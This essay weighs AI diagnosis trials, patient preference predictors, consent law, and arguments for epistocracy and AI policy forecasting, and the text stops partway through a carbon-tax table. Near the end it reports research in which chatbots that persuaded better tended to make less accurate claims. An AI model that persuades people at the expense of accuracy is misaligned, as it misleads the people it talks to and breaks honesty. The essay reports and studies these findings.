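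The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors find after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and did not cause more false alarms.

These percentages may overstate the benefit. They correspond to about 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 without it. Screening with AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer turned up later. This means most of the extra cancers would not have turned up within two years without AI. Some were probably dangerous cancers caught early, and others might never have caused harm. The trial has not shown that screening with AI reduces deaths.

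*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial in Kenya that measured patients' outcomes. Clinical officers, who have three years of training, provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers randomly gave about half of 103 officers an AI tool that read their notes during each visit and commented on the diagnosis and treatment. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 percent of the patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated failure rate was slightly lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

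Experts who reviewed the notes rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with AI. An earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits in the same network of clinics had also found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors. But these improvements did not clearly make patients healthier, perhaps because most people with a fever or a cough recover within two weeks anyway. Reviewers also checked 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and thought 92 percent of the advice safe and appropriate, but the officers had followed it fully in only about 20 percent of cases.

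Neither trial compared AI with doctors directly. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) came closer. At a clinic in Boston, 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google chatbot, up to five days before an appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90 percent of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and ranked it first for 56 percent. Physicians who didn't know who had written what rated the chatbot's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective.

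AMIE was at a disadvantage because it could not examine patients. The clinicians also had an unusual advantage because they received AMIE's list before the appointment. No test ever confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the patients, and the study can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's health because it had no comparison group. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* reports that a nationwide randomised study is under way.

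The results that favour AI most come from written records and simulations. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the records of 79 emergency patients to OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced doctors. Using only the information available when each patient arrived, o1 named the right disease or something very close in 66 percent of cases, while the doctors did so in 54 and 48 percent. (Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives the published figures as 67 percent for the model and 55 percent for physicians.) The model's lead over the better doctor was nine patients at arrival and three by admission. None of these diagnoses affected patients' care, and emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first, which is a different skill from naming the disease. International Business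 Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system also beat generalist doctors and chose cheaper tests in a simulation.

AI can now match or beat doctors at diagnosing from written information. The models in the Boston and Kenyan studies are already old, and newer ones are probably better. There is still little evidence that patients live longer or feel better when their doctors use AI.

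### What better advice changes

Suppose the evidence improves and an AI system is clearly more accurate than any doctor. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers the view that people should then replace their own reasoning with the system's verdict, because adding weaker reasons can only make their judgments less accurate.

An example shows why deferring to the system is tempting. Suppose a patient has to answer 100 yes-or-no questions about her health. The system is right 90 percent of the time, she is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the system will be right on about 36 of those and the patient on about 6.

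Lange rejects full replacement. He thinks people should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but not if the question is outside the field where it has proved reliable, if it shows bias or recurring errors, if an equally reliable authority disagrees, or if they know something it probably didn't take into account. If a woman stopped taking her tablets a month ago and told nobody, she has a good reason to doubt a diagnosis based on the assumption that she took them.

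This rule is sensible for deciding what to believe, but a patient who follows it may accept that she almost certainly has cancer and still refuse chemotherapy. Software's recommendations can also depend on a judgment about which outcomes matter, without anyone noticing. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) warns that if a model tends to recommend aggressive treatment and the patient doesn't favour it, the mismatch can determine which specialists she sees and which conversations about her goals never happen.

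### Telling patients about AI

Doctors don't usually tell patients which textbook they consulted or which colleague they asked. In "Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence" (2020), the law professor Glenn Cohen argued that American consent law probably doesn't require them to mention AI either, with some exceptions, such as when a patient asks. Under the test in *Montgomery*, the duty to mention AI would depend on whether a reasonable patient would attach significance to its use. She might well care that software had judged her scan normal with little human checking, but hardly care that it had tidied the doctor's notes.

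Legislators have started to require disclosure. Since 2021 French law has required health professionals who use a machine-learning device for diagnosis or treatment to make sure the patient knows. Texas requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. When generative AI writes a message about a patient's health, California requires a notice that AI wrote it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. The American Medical Association's principles also call for disclosure when AI directly affects a patient's care.

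Laws on refusing AI are much weaker. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by a machine. If a radiologist looks at the software's result and signs the report, that right usually doesn't apply. A patient can still decline the scan or the treatment, but none of these rules gives her a general right to a diagnosis without AI.

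In "The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence" (2020), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should have this right, for three reasons. Patients work out what they want partly by talking to a doctor, and AI may displace that conversation. AI systems can be biased in ways that nobody can see from the outside. Patients may also reasonably worry about what AI will do to health care and society, and not want to contribute to it.

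Iñigo de Miguel Beriain, a legal scholar, replied that he accepts the right but not this basis for it. If the right depends on a patient's concerns being rational, somebody has to judge whether they are, and the law doesn't require that of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. He would base the right on autonomy and pluralism, and limit it where it would seriously harm the patient, cost too much or deprive other patients of care.

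A more basic difficulty is that bodily integrity doesn't support Ploug and Holm's right to refuse AI very well, because software that reads a scan never touches the patient. A patient who refuses AI wants the hospital to care for her in a different way, rather than to leave her body alone as she would if she refused a needle. *Burke* lets patients refuse treatment but not demand a particular kind.

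The extra work for radiologists depends on how many people opt out. In the Swedish trial's earlier results, AI cut the radiologists' reading by about 44 percent, from two readings per woman to roughly 1.1. If one woman in 20 insisted on two human readers, the total work would rise by only about 4 percent. If half of them did, it would rise by about 40 percent, and other women would wait longer. Eventually, there may also be few doctors who can diagnose well without AI. Agweyu and colleagues mention the worry that relying on it could erode clinicians' skills.

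A reasonable rule would let patients opt out of AI diagnosis if the hospital can still offer a competent human diagnosis at modest cost and tells them how much accuracy they are giving up. Many surgeons already operate on Jehovah's Witnesses without blood transfusions on similar terms. Requiring hospitals to maintain a second, less accurate service for the few who want it would be much harder to justify.

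### Guessing what she would want

Medical facts may be easier for software to determine than a patient's preferences. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that many decisions depend on how the patient weighs the risks and benefits. When she can't say what she would want, doctors usually ask her family.

Families often wrongly predict what a patient would want. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies in which researchers asked patients what they would want in imaginary situations and asked relatives or other chosen decision-makers to predict the answers. The predictions were right 68 percent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the decision-maker or had already discussed treatment with them.

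In 2014 Wendler and Annette Rid proposed a patient preference predictor, software that estimates which treatment a patient would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health and values, and about what they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would then match an unconscious patient to the people most like her.

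Suppose 70 out of 100 churchgoing widows over 80 say they would refuse a ventilator after a severe stroke. The predictor would give every such widow a 70 percent chance of refusing. If doctors always followed it, they would be wrong about 30 of the 100. A bigger survey would make the 70 percent more precise, but it wouldn't show which widows would accept a ventilator.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* tested models on a single question, whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The models predicted the answer correctly up to 70.6 percent of the time, more often than the participants' own partners did. That figure means little without knowing how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 70 percent did, a doctor who assumed that everyone wanted it would be right almost as often.

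Critics objected that a prediction from other people's answers doesn't respect the patient's own reasons. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model on the patient's own material, such as her writing and past treatment decisions. The model would then answer questions about treatment as she might have.

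Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that using a model to predict a patient's choices from her messages can't work as intended. If the messages show what she would want, her family and doctors can read them. If they don't, the model will produce something that sounds like her but is based on what people in general want. This is a strong objection to letting the model answer as if it were her. It is a weaker objection to using AI to search her messages, because nobody can read twenty years of emails in an emergency. Software that found and displayed the relevant messages would be useful even if it predicted nothing.

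Tests of language models have been modest so far. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* cites earlier work in which models such as GPT-4 correctly predicted average patients' choices about 70 percent of the time, but says it is still unclear whether they can predict individual patients' choices. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients created from real cancer patients' survey answers. Each made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, health side effects and cost, and GPT-4 had to predict some choices it hadn't seen. Synthetic patients' choices roughly follow a statistical formula, whereas real people change their minds. Neither test used a model trained on a real patient's own writing.

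Medical records can also mislead a model that predicts patients' choices. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this partly to mistrust of medicine. A model trained on these records would predict that a Black patient wants resuscitation partly because other Black patients didn't trust their doctors.

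### Speaking for someone who can't

In many countries, when a patient has lost the capacity to make medical decisions, doctors and relatives have to choose what she would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what she would have decided from the moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. Software can help only with the factual question.

There is still a good reason to use an AI that predicts patients' preferences. Most people never write an advance directive, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes, so the realistic alternative is a frightened relative who misjudges the patient's wishes about a third of the time. In surveys, most patients prefer whichever method predicts their wishes more accurately, while relatives overwhelmingly think they should decide whether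 to use a predictor. Some relatives said they would ignore an accurate one because they chose what they thought was best for the patient.

Since the decision is about the patient's life, her preference should count for more. A hospital could ask her on admission whether she wants a predictor to be consulted if she loses capacity, and how much weight it should have against her family's view. If she never said, relatives should see the prediction and the evidence behind it, so they can point out what it missed. And if she resists treatment after losing capacity, doctors have to take that into account too, as the judge did when he ruled against amputating Mr B's foot.

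### Why "you'll be glad" isn't consent

Using a predictor to override a patient who *can* decide raises a different question. If software had analysed everything Ms C ever wrote and correctly predicted that she would be glad a year later if her doctors forced her to have dialysis, would that prediction have made it permissible to force her?

Something close to this happened in Texas. In July 1973 Donald Cowart, aged 25, was burned over about two-thirds of his body in a gas explosion that killed his father. The treatment was agonising, and he begged his doctors to stop. A psychiatrist found him competent, but the doctors went on treating him for more than a year. He lost his sight and most of his fingers. Cowart later became a lawyer, married, and said he was happy, but he maintained for the rest of his life that the doctors had been wrong to treat him against his will.

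A prediction that he would be glad to be alive would have been right, but the doctors could not have inferred from it whether he would approve of the force they used on him. They would have needed to predict his approval separately.

Even that can be misleading, because the treatment may help to cause the approval. People adapt to new lives and become attached to what is in them. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues in "'I'll Be Glad I Did It' Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires" (2009) that being reasonably glad about a past choice doesn't show that it was the right one. A patient who keeps her damaged foot may be glad she did, but she might have been equally glad if surgeons had removed it. Both predictions could be accurate, so her doctor can't use either one to decide what to do.

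Now suppose that she would approve of the force and would regret having refused. Her doctors still don't have her consent, because consent is something a person does, not an attitude that others can detect in her. Ronald Dworkin made a similar point in political philosophy when he wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If she approves later, she may forgive the doctors or decide she has no complaint. But she was saying no when they held her down, and she doesn't have the final say if her refusal stops counting whenever someone can prove it mistaken.

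A better use of an accurate prediction is to tell the patient about it. A doctor could say that people with her values are nearly always glad they had dialysis, and show her what she wrote about wanting to see her grandchildren. She may then change her mind without anyone forcing her, and if she still refuses, she will have weighed the best evidence there is about her own future.

The best case for acting on a prediction alone is therefore one where there is no time to tell the patient. Suppose a patient with capacity, tired of being prodded, tells the staff not to touch her arm. A nurse then sees that her drip contains the wrong drug, which will stop her heart within seconds, and he pulls out the line without asking. Almost everyone would say he did the right thing. The patient would agree, because she already wanted to live when she refused and meant only that she didn't want to be bothered.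 The nurse uses the prediction to work out what her refusal meant, and Lord Donaldson also allowed doctors to ask that question.

This reasoning might extend to the man who refuses an urgent operation because he misunderstands a medical fact. A very accurate predictor could address the usual fear about operating on him, which is that doctors will mistake disagreement for misunderstanding. It would show that he would agree as soon as he understood the fact, whereas Georgette Malette would have kept refusing blood however well she understood the risk. Someone who thinks a person's say over his body is absolute will still object to operating on him while he protests. But if the operation can't wait and his refusal depends entirely on the mistake, the case for going ahead is strong. That argument would not have justified treating Cowart, who understood what his doctors were offering and had more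 than a year to make that clear.

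## From a patient's refusal to a citizen's vote

Suppose 100 people have the same illness, which has two treatments. One is better for all of them, but 60 prefer the worse one. If each patient chooses for herself, 60 people get the worse treatment, and all 60 asked for it. Now suppose the hospital can offer only one treatment, so the patients vote. The worse one wins 60 to 40, and the 40 who chose correctly can't have the treatment they wanted.

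In the first case, a doctor who knew which treatment was better would have reason to step in to protect 60 people from their own mistake. In the second, she would also have reason to protect the other 40 from a mistake that the 60 had made for them. If only 40 had preferred the worse treatment, the vote would have chosen the better one, but those 40 would still have been unable to decide for themselves.

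### What a vote does that a refusal doesn't

A patient's refusal is self-regarding, meaning that it mainly affects her, while a vote is other-regarding. Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice other-regarding. Mill's test is harm, but the law also forbids harmless trespass. Someone who naps in a stranger's empty house and leaves it as he found it does no damage, but he uses something that isn't his. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, therefore allows that a choice may be other-regarding either because it harms people or because it interferes with their freedom to use what is theirs as they see fit. By the second test, a vote for a tax is other-regarding even if the tax does everyone good.

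A single vote almost never decides an election, and Jason Brennan accepts in *Polluting the Polls* that one bad vote does very little expected harm. He argues that people should still avoid taking part in collectively harmful activities. One might say the same to a healthy person who skips a vaccine in a well-vaccinated town. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) adds that a vote is a share of power whatever its effects. Anyone who denies this, he says, seems committed to the view that people lose no power when they lose the vote.

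A refusal can also only block treatment, while a vote can help force people to act. When Georgette Malette refused blood, her doctors only had to withhold it. A citizen who votes for conscription helps send other people to war, and if she votes against it and loses, she can't exempt even herself. A voter therefore has more power over other people than a patient has, but less over herself.

Estlund thinks that giving every citizen a veto over every law would probably be wrong as well as impractical. One unreasonable person could block a law that everyone else needed, or block the repeal of an existing law, however unjust, as a single slaveholder could have done to keep slavery legal.

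Brennan has suggested instead that a council of experts, chosen for their competence, could veto laws it judged incompetent. Even without the power to make laws, such a council could deprive people of something they need. If it blocked unemployment benefit, the unemployed would go without, whereas a patient who refuses a drug takes nothing from anyone else. Goldstein's *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem* raises another objection, based on an account by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In that account, elites who feared revolution extended the vote because the poor had no reason to trust a promise of redistribution that the elites could later break. Universal suffrage made the promise credible, since elites could take it back only by abolishing the vote. A council whose members want different things from the typical voter would make the promise less credible again, though Goldstein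 leaves open by how much.

Patients can also usually change doctors, while few citizens can easily change states. Brennan points out that a citizen "cannot walk away" if a judge or politician makes a capricious decision. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume argued similarly against the idea that people accept a government by staying in its territory. He compared those who stay to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. John Locke had argued that anyone who enjoys a state's benefits consents to its rule. Estlund replies that people could then consent without realising it, although the point of requiring consent is to let them decide whether to come under someone's authority.

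A citizen can't easily leave a government of experts, so she needs more protection from it than a patient needs from a doctor she can dismiss. But the difficulty of leaving is a problem for anyone who claims a right to rule, including voters. She can't get away from ignorant fellow voters either, and she never agreed to be ruled by them, so any authority they have over her must come from something other than consent.

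### Refusing when one ought to agree

In 1978 Robert McFall of Pittsburgh was dying of aplastic anaemia, a disease in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. Tests suggested that his cousin David Shimp could donate marrow, but Shimp refused, and McFall sued him. Judge John Flaherty called the refusal "morally indefensible" but would not order the donation. McFall died soon afterwards.

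Estlund's view fits this ruling, because he thinks that even a wrongful refusal protects a person's body. But he thinks it does not exempt the person from authority, as in his example of the man who owes his neighbour help with her garage. Estlund calls the reason *normative consent*, meaning that someone who would be wrong to refuse an authority is under it as if he had agreed.

Nearly everyone accepts that some consent is void, such as an agreement to lend a car at gunpoint. Estlund asks why a refusal should never be void. Voiding Shimp's refusal would have allowed a doctor to push a needle into his hip, whereas voiding the other man's refusal to help in the garage only gives him a duty, which his neighbour may not enforce. Estlund points out in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* that people often acquire duties without agreeing to them, for example when they come across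 someone who needs help.

Governments don't ask most citizens for their consent, so most have never had the chance to refuse it. In reply to this objection, discussed in *Normative consent and authority*, Estlund thinks it is enough for authority that refusing would have been wrong if somebody had asked.

Estlund extends the argument from the garage to the state by starting with criminal courts. A world without them would be a humanitarian disaster, and everyone has some duty to help prevent it. Part of the remedy is for people to commit to obeying their local courts. Estlund thinks this commitment is valuable in itself, apart from the obedience it produces, so anyone asked to make it would be wrong to refuse. He then makes the same argument for democracy, provided that it does better than chance at making just laws and that there is no undemocratic system that every reasonable person would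 consider better.

Hagemeier (2022) objects that consent adds nothing to this argument, and calls this the bypass objection. Suppose the man ought to agree to help in the garage because his neighbour has helped him so often. Her past help already explains why he should do as she asks, whether or not we imagine that he agreed.

Estlund can answer that a duty to commit oneself differs from a duty to do the thing. Someone who lends money to a friend may want a promise of repayment as well as the money back. But this answer creates another problem. Suppose a man ought to promise his dying friend that he will look after her dog, and he refuses. He has let her down, but he hasn't made the promise. If the dog later goes to a shelter, he may have behaved badly again, but he hasn't broken his word. It is hard to see why someone who ought to accept an authority, but refuses, should be bound as if he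 had accepted it.

Edmundson (2011) argues that Estlund's theory of normative consent lacks too many of the virtues of ordinary consent to explain why citizens must obey the state. The most obvious virtue it lacks is control. Estlund objected to Locke's theory because it put people under an authority without letting them decide, and normative consent does the same to anyone who ought to have agreed.

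The idea would also be alarming if it applied to bodies. Manson considers its use for organ donation after death. Under an ordinary opt-out scheme, doctors still need a dead person's consent but treat his silence as giving it. Under normative consent, doctors would not need his consent if he had a duty to donate. Estlund avoids this result by limiting the theory to authority, which is also why it can't be used against patients. Even if Ms B had had a duty to accept her ventilator, that duty would not have given her doctors permission to keep it on.

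Normative consent doesn't help expert rulers much either. They would have to show that citizens would be wrong to refuse their authority. That might be true if the alternative were chaos, but it is much less clear if the alternative is a democracy that works tolerably well.

### When the gap in competence is large

Estlund's *Epistocratic Paternalism* asks whether the usual limits on a person's right to make her own mistakes also apply to voters. The 2019 draft makes the comparison in four steps:

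1. Each person has a right against interference in her self-regarding choices. Others can't normally override it just by showing that they would prevent a mistake.
2. That right gives way to a sufficient *competence gap*. Others may sometimes take over if her competence is below some threshold and they would avoid serious enough errors, as adults do for young children.
3. Each person also has a right against asymmetrical subjection, which means that nobody should have legal power over her that she doesn't have over them.
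4. If a competence gap can limit the first right, it may also limit the second.

Estlund does not claim that democracy frees people from one another's power. The citizen who votes against conscription and loses still has to serve. But the people who outvoted her are subject to her vote in the same way. If graduates had two votes each, they would have more power over her than she had over them, even though they obeyed the same laws. Unequal votes don't always give some people more power over others. If only historians could vote on street names, they would have more influence than other people over the names, but arguably no power over anyone.

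The size of the gap between voters and experts matters, and so does the voters' own level of competence. If voters choose the better of two policies 80 percent of the time and a panel of experts does so 95 percent of the time, the panel makes 15 fewer mistakes in every 100 decisions. The difference is the same if the voters are right 40 percent of the time and the panel 55 percent. But the voters are plausibly below the threshold of competence only in the second case. In the first, they are more like Ms C, who had enough capacity to refuse dialysis.

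Estlund thinks the direct argument from a patient's refusal to a citizen's vote is weak. On this argument, experts may not overrule competent voters for their own good because doctors may not overrule a competent patient for hers. The argument would be fairly simple if the people were a single person with a right to run its own life, but he doubts that a collective has such rights. Even if it did, its members would not be governing themselves. For example, the 40 patients who lost the vote at the hospital would still have got a treatment that others chose.

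The argument is no stronger when applied to voters individually. A person has a strong claim to decide about her own surgery, which explains most of what is wrong with paternalism, but she has a much weaker claim to a share in deciding what happens to other people. The abstract of the published *Epistocratic Paternalism* similarly concludes that a right to collective self-rule does not by itself settle whether people who know enough may rule.

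In *Why Paternalists Must Endorse Epistocracy*, Brennan and Freiman (2022) use the comparison against paternalists like Sarah Conly, who would ban cigarettes. They argue that if the state may protect smokers from their own irrationality, it may also protect voters from theirs by restricting the vote, and that the case for restricting the vote may even be stronger.

This is a fair challenge, but the two restrictions differ. A smoker who can't buy cigarettes may live longer even if everyone else goes on smoking. A voter who loses only her own vote gains almost nothing, because that vote was very unlikely to decide the election. She benefits only if many other people lose theirs too, and then the restriction mostly protects her from their votes.

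Estlund also identifies a difference between paternalistic laws and unequal votes that gives democrats an opening. A law that makes drivers wear seat belts is paternalistic, but it applies to the legislators who passed it and the citizens who elected them. It doesn't give anyone power over others that they lack over him. So the fact that people accept some paternalistic laws doesn't show that they should accept unequal votes. The right against asymmetrical subjection may have fewer exceptions than the right against paternalism. It has at least one, since children can't vote, and Estlund thinks democrats need to explain why the threshold for voting should stay near its present level rather than rise much higher.

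### Disqualifying people without crowning anyone

Brennan's argument for raising the threshold starts with juries. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man because he is a Muslim. He argues that the state should not enforce these verdicts, even if the defendants are guilty. A jury's good decisions in other cases do not justify enforcing a verdict like these against a defendant.

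Brennan generalises this into a *competence principle*. He says it is unjust to take away people's lives, liberty or property by force, or seriously alter their prospects, through decisions that are incompetent or come from incompetent people. Governments make decisions with these effects and voters choose governments, so he argues that voters also owe it to the people they govern not to expose them to undue risk.

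Brennan has a reply to the charge that he infers a right to rule from expertise. He claims only that incompetence disqualifies people from power, which he calls the anti-authority tenet. In a comment at Econlib (2011), he acknowledged that this tenet alone does not give power to anyone. Estlund's question to the expert, "what makes you boss?", can also fairly be asked of an ignorant voter.

A similar principle applies in medicine. The state forbids quacks to perform surgery, even on willing patients, but this doesn't commit it to letting good surgeons operate on whomever they like. A surgeon needs both a licence and the patient's consent.

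Voters who pass Brennan's test have only the equivalent of a doctor's licence. Suppose 40 of 100 citizens lose the vote for incompetence. The other 60 still make laws for all 100, and each one's share of power rises from 1/100 to 1/60. The incompetence of the 40 may explain why they shouldn't rule the 60, but it doesn't explain why the 60 should rule them. If the 60 should rule because they know better, Brennan needs the authority tenet after all.

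He could reply that somebody has to make the laws, and that he is only comparing two imperfect systems. He grants, for the sake of argument, that restricting the vote is unjust, but thinks this is no worse than the voting age, which excludes some very capable 17-year-olds. He thinks letting everyone vote is worse because it resembles enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent.

The comparison with the voting age is incomplete because everyone who reaches 18 gets the vote automatically, while a competence rule could exclude someone for life. Brennan says that almost anyone could qualify with enough effort, but making that effort is easier for a person with free evenings than for one with two jobs.

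The jury comparison is imperfect too, because a court that throws out a prejudiced verdict can order a new trial with jurors drawn from the same public. Better voters also wouldn't automatically satisfy Brennan's principle. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* objects that restricting the vote can't guarantee a competent decision, and Brennan himself insists that a good record doesn't excuse a bad verdict.

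Knowledge also does not guarantee good intentions. Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, accuses Brennan of confusing competence with trustworthiness. An accountant who understands the tax code, for example, may be the person best able to vote for a loophole that benefits him. *Second-Order Political Equality and the Limits of Civic Accountability* (2026), a reply to another defence of such restrictions, objects that the restrictions favour one idea of what voting is for over other reasonable ones. Someone who thinks voters should judge the common good will want them to know some economics, while someone who thinks they should speak up for their own interests may care more that poor people can make their poverty known.

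Even if informed people vote better than uninformed people with similar lives, an electorate of informed people may do worse. Ingham and Wiens call this the objection from selection bias. Suppose a town of 1,000 voters has to decide whether to close a smelter, and closing it is the right choice. People who live downwind breathe the smoke, so they are more likely to get the answer right, but people upwind are better informed on average.

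| Voters | Number | Share who vote rightly | Right votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downwind, uninformed | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| Downwind, informed | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| Upwind, uninformed | 150 | 30% | 45 |
| Upwind, informed | 250 | 40% | 100 |

Informed voters do better on each side of the smelter. If everyone votes, 51.5 percent vote to close the smelter and it closes, but if only informed people vote, 48.6 percent vote to close it and it stays open.

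Brennan cites the Germans who voted for the Nazis as proof that bad voting can be disastrous. Their votes were disastrous, but education gave little protection against voting that way. Nazi students won control of the national student union in 1931, two years before Hitler came to power.

### Answers from equality

Even if a way of choosing voters avoided all these problems and produced better laws, the people it excluded could still object that it made them inferiors. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people have a claim against social hierarchy, and that political inequality can create such a hierarchy. Thomas Christiano argues that equal votes publicly acknowledge that everyone's interests count equally. Neither argument requires ordinary voters to be as accurate as experts.

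Estlund asks how much such claims can justify. If equal votes led to slightly worse roads, most people would accept that. If they led to thousands of avoidable deaths every year, or to laws that treated a minority far more unjustly, equality would be harder to justify to the victims. Ms B's refusal raised no such question, because she was the one who would die. The English courts could therefore treat her best interests as irrelevant, but a defender of equal votes can't dismiss the interests of everyone else a vote affects.

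Democracies also tolerate a good deal of political inequality. Landa and Pevnick argue in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* that representative government can't be defended as a way of stopping some citizens from ruling others. A few hundred legislators make laws for millions of people. If this is acceptable because voters can take the power back, then voters could also give experts considerable power on the same terms. Equality is a better objection to experts who appoint themselves or whom nobody can remove.

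### Answers from democracy's own record

The other way to defend equal votes is to show that democracies govern well enough to make the experts' advantage small. Estlund thinks equality probably needs this support. He argues that democracy doesn't have to be very accurate, just as a jury system doesn't have to be infallible for its verdicts to deserve respect. But if juries decided cases at random, people would have little reason to respect their verdicts.

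*Epistocracy and Public Interests* defends the Interests Argument, which gives a reason to expect democracies to do better than that. A government risks losing power by ignoring people who can vote, but not by ignoring people who can't. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels have cast doubt on this by arguing that elections don't make governments responsive, partly because voters are often bad at judging governments' performance. Brennan cites research in which voters punish politicians for the weather.

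The economist Amartya Sen's work on famine suggests that voters can do better when the stakes are obvious. He observed that no substantial famine has occurred in a working democracy with a free press. Bengal had a catastrophic famine in 1943 under British rule, and tens of millions of people died in China's famine around 1960. A voter doesn't need to understand grain markets to know that her family is hungry, and a government that faces an election has a strong reason to feed her.

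This evidence is limited because democracies also tend to be richer than other states, which helps to prevent famine, and because no country has tried Brennan's system, so nobody knows whether it would do as well. Bagg observes in *The Power of the Multitude* that defenders of the wisdom of ordinary voters have relied largely on analogies and formal results. But Sen's finding suggests that people who might starve should have the vote, whether or not they could pass an economics exam.

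The two defences can work together, because the better a democracy governs, the less harm equality has to outweigh. They also make the citizen's claim depend on results, unlike the patient's. C could keep his foot even if that was a bad choice, provided he had capacity. If voters kept choosing governments that let people starve, and a fair alternative would reliably keep those people fed, the case for leaving the decision with the voters would be much weaker.

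## Accurate AI policy advice and the citizen's right to reject it

The case for letting voters decide depends partly on how much better someone else would do. Human experts have a mixed record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that specialists' political forecasts were often little better than guesses. An AI system might one day do much better than voters or experts, and its builders could publish its forecasts so everyone could check them.

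### What AI systems can do now

Researchers often score forecasts by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, averaged over many questions, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model scored 0.101 on its ForecastBench test, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, scored 0.081. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028. Companies have released much stronger models since then, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed.

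Most of these questions are about whether something will happen by a certain date. A government needs to know what would happen if it raised a tax, which is harder to test. The closest evidence comes from a 2024 study by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly (0.85) with the real effects. But those effects were changes in survey answers, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4 can predict what a tax would do to jobs over ten years.

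Governments already use AI for more routine work. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* describes it spreading through American public administration "largely without our notice or consent". Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) add in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that it helps governments allocate resources and increasingly informs court decisions. In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion.

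Albania seemed to go furthest when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as minister for public procurement in September 2025 and promised that it would make tenders free of corruption. In law, Diella is software for which Rama answers, because the president's decree made him responsible for the virtual minister and the constitution allows only people who could sit in parliament to be ministers. In December 2025, a court put the head of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated rigged tenders.

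Whether citizens say they would accept decisions made by AI depends on how researchers ask. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51 percent of Europeans supported giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge different ways of making decisions in the European Union. Participants rated politicians helped by AI about as highly as politicians alone for the quality of the process and its results, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

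In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) gave 181 people decisions that went against their stated views on subjects such as the minimum wage. Those who first explored a display of other participants' likely positions, with recordings of the experiences behind them, trusted the process more and considered it more legitimate. AI interviewed people and estimated their views, but the decision followed the majority.

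*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An earlier study by Hackenburg and others, with about 77,000 participants, found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A citizen who finds an AI system convincing therefore has little reason to conclude that it is right.

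### A carbon tax with a perfect forecast

Suppose a country of 10 million households is considering a carbon tax that would raise $10 billion a year. An AI system forecasts the effects, and everyone rightly believes the forecast. The government could return the money in equal payments of $1,000 per household, or it could cut income tax, which would make the economy slightly larger. The table shows how much the average household in each group would gain or lose per year, excluding any climate benefit.

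| Group | Households | Equal payments | Income tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer, in cities | 4 million | +$400 | −$100 |
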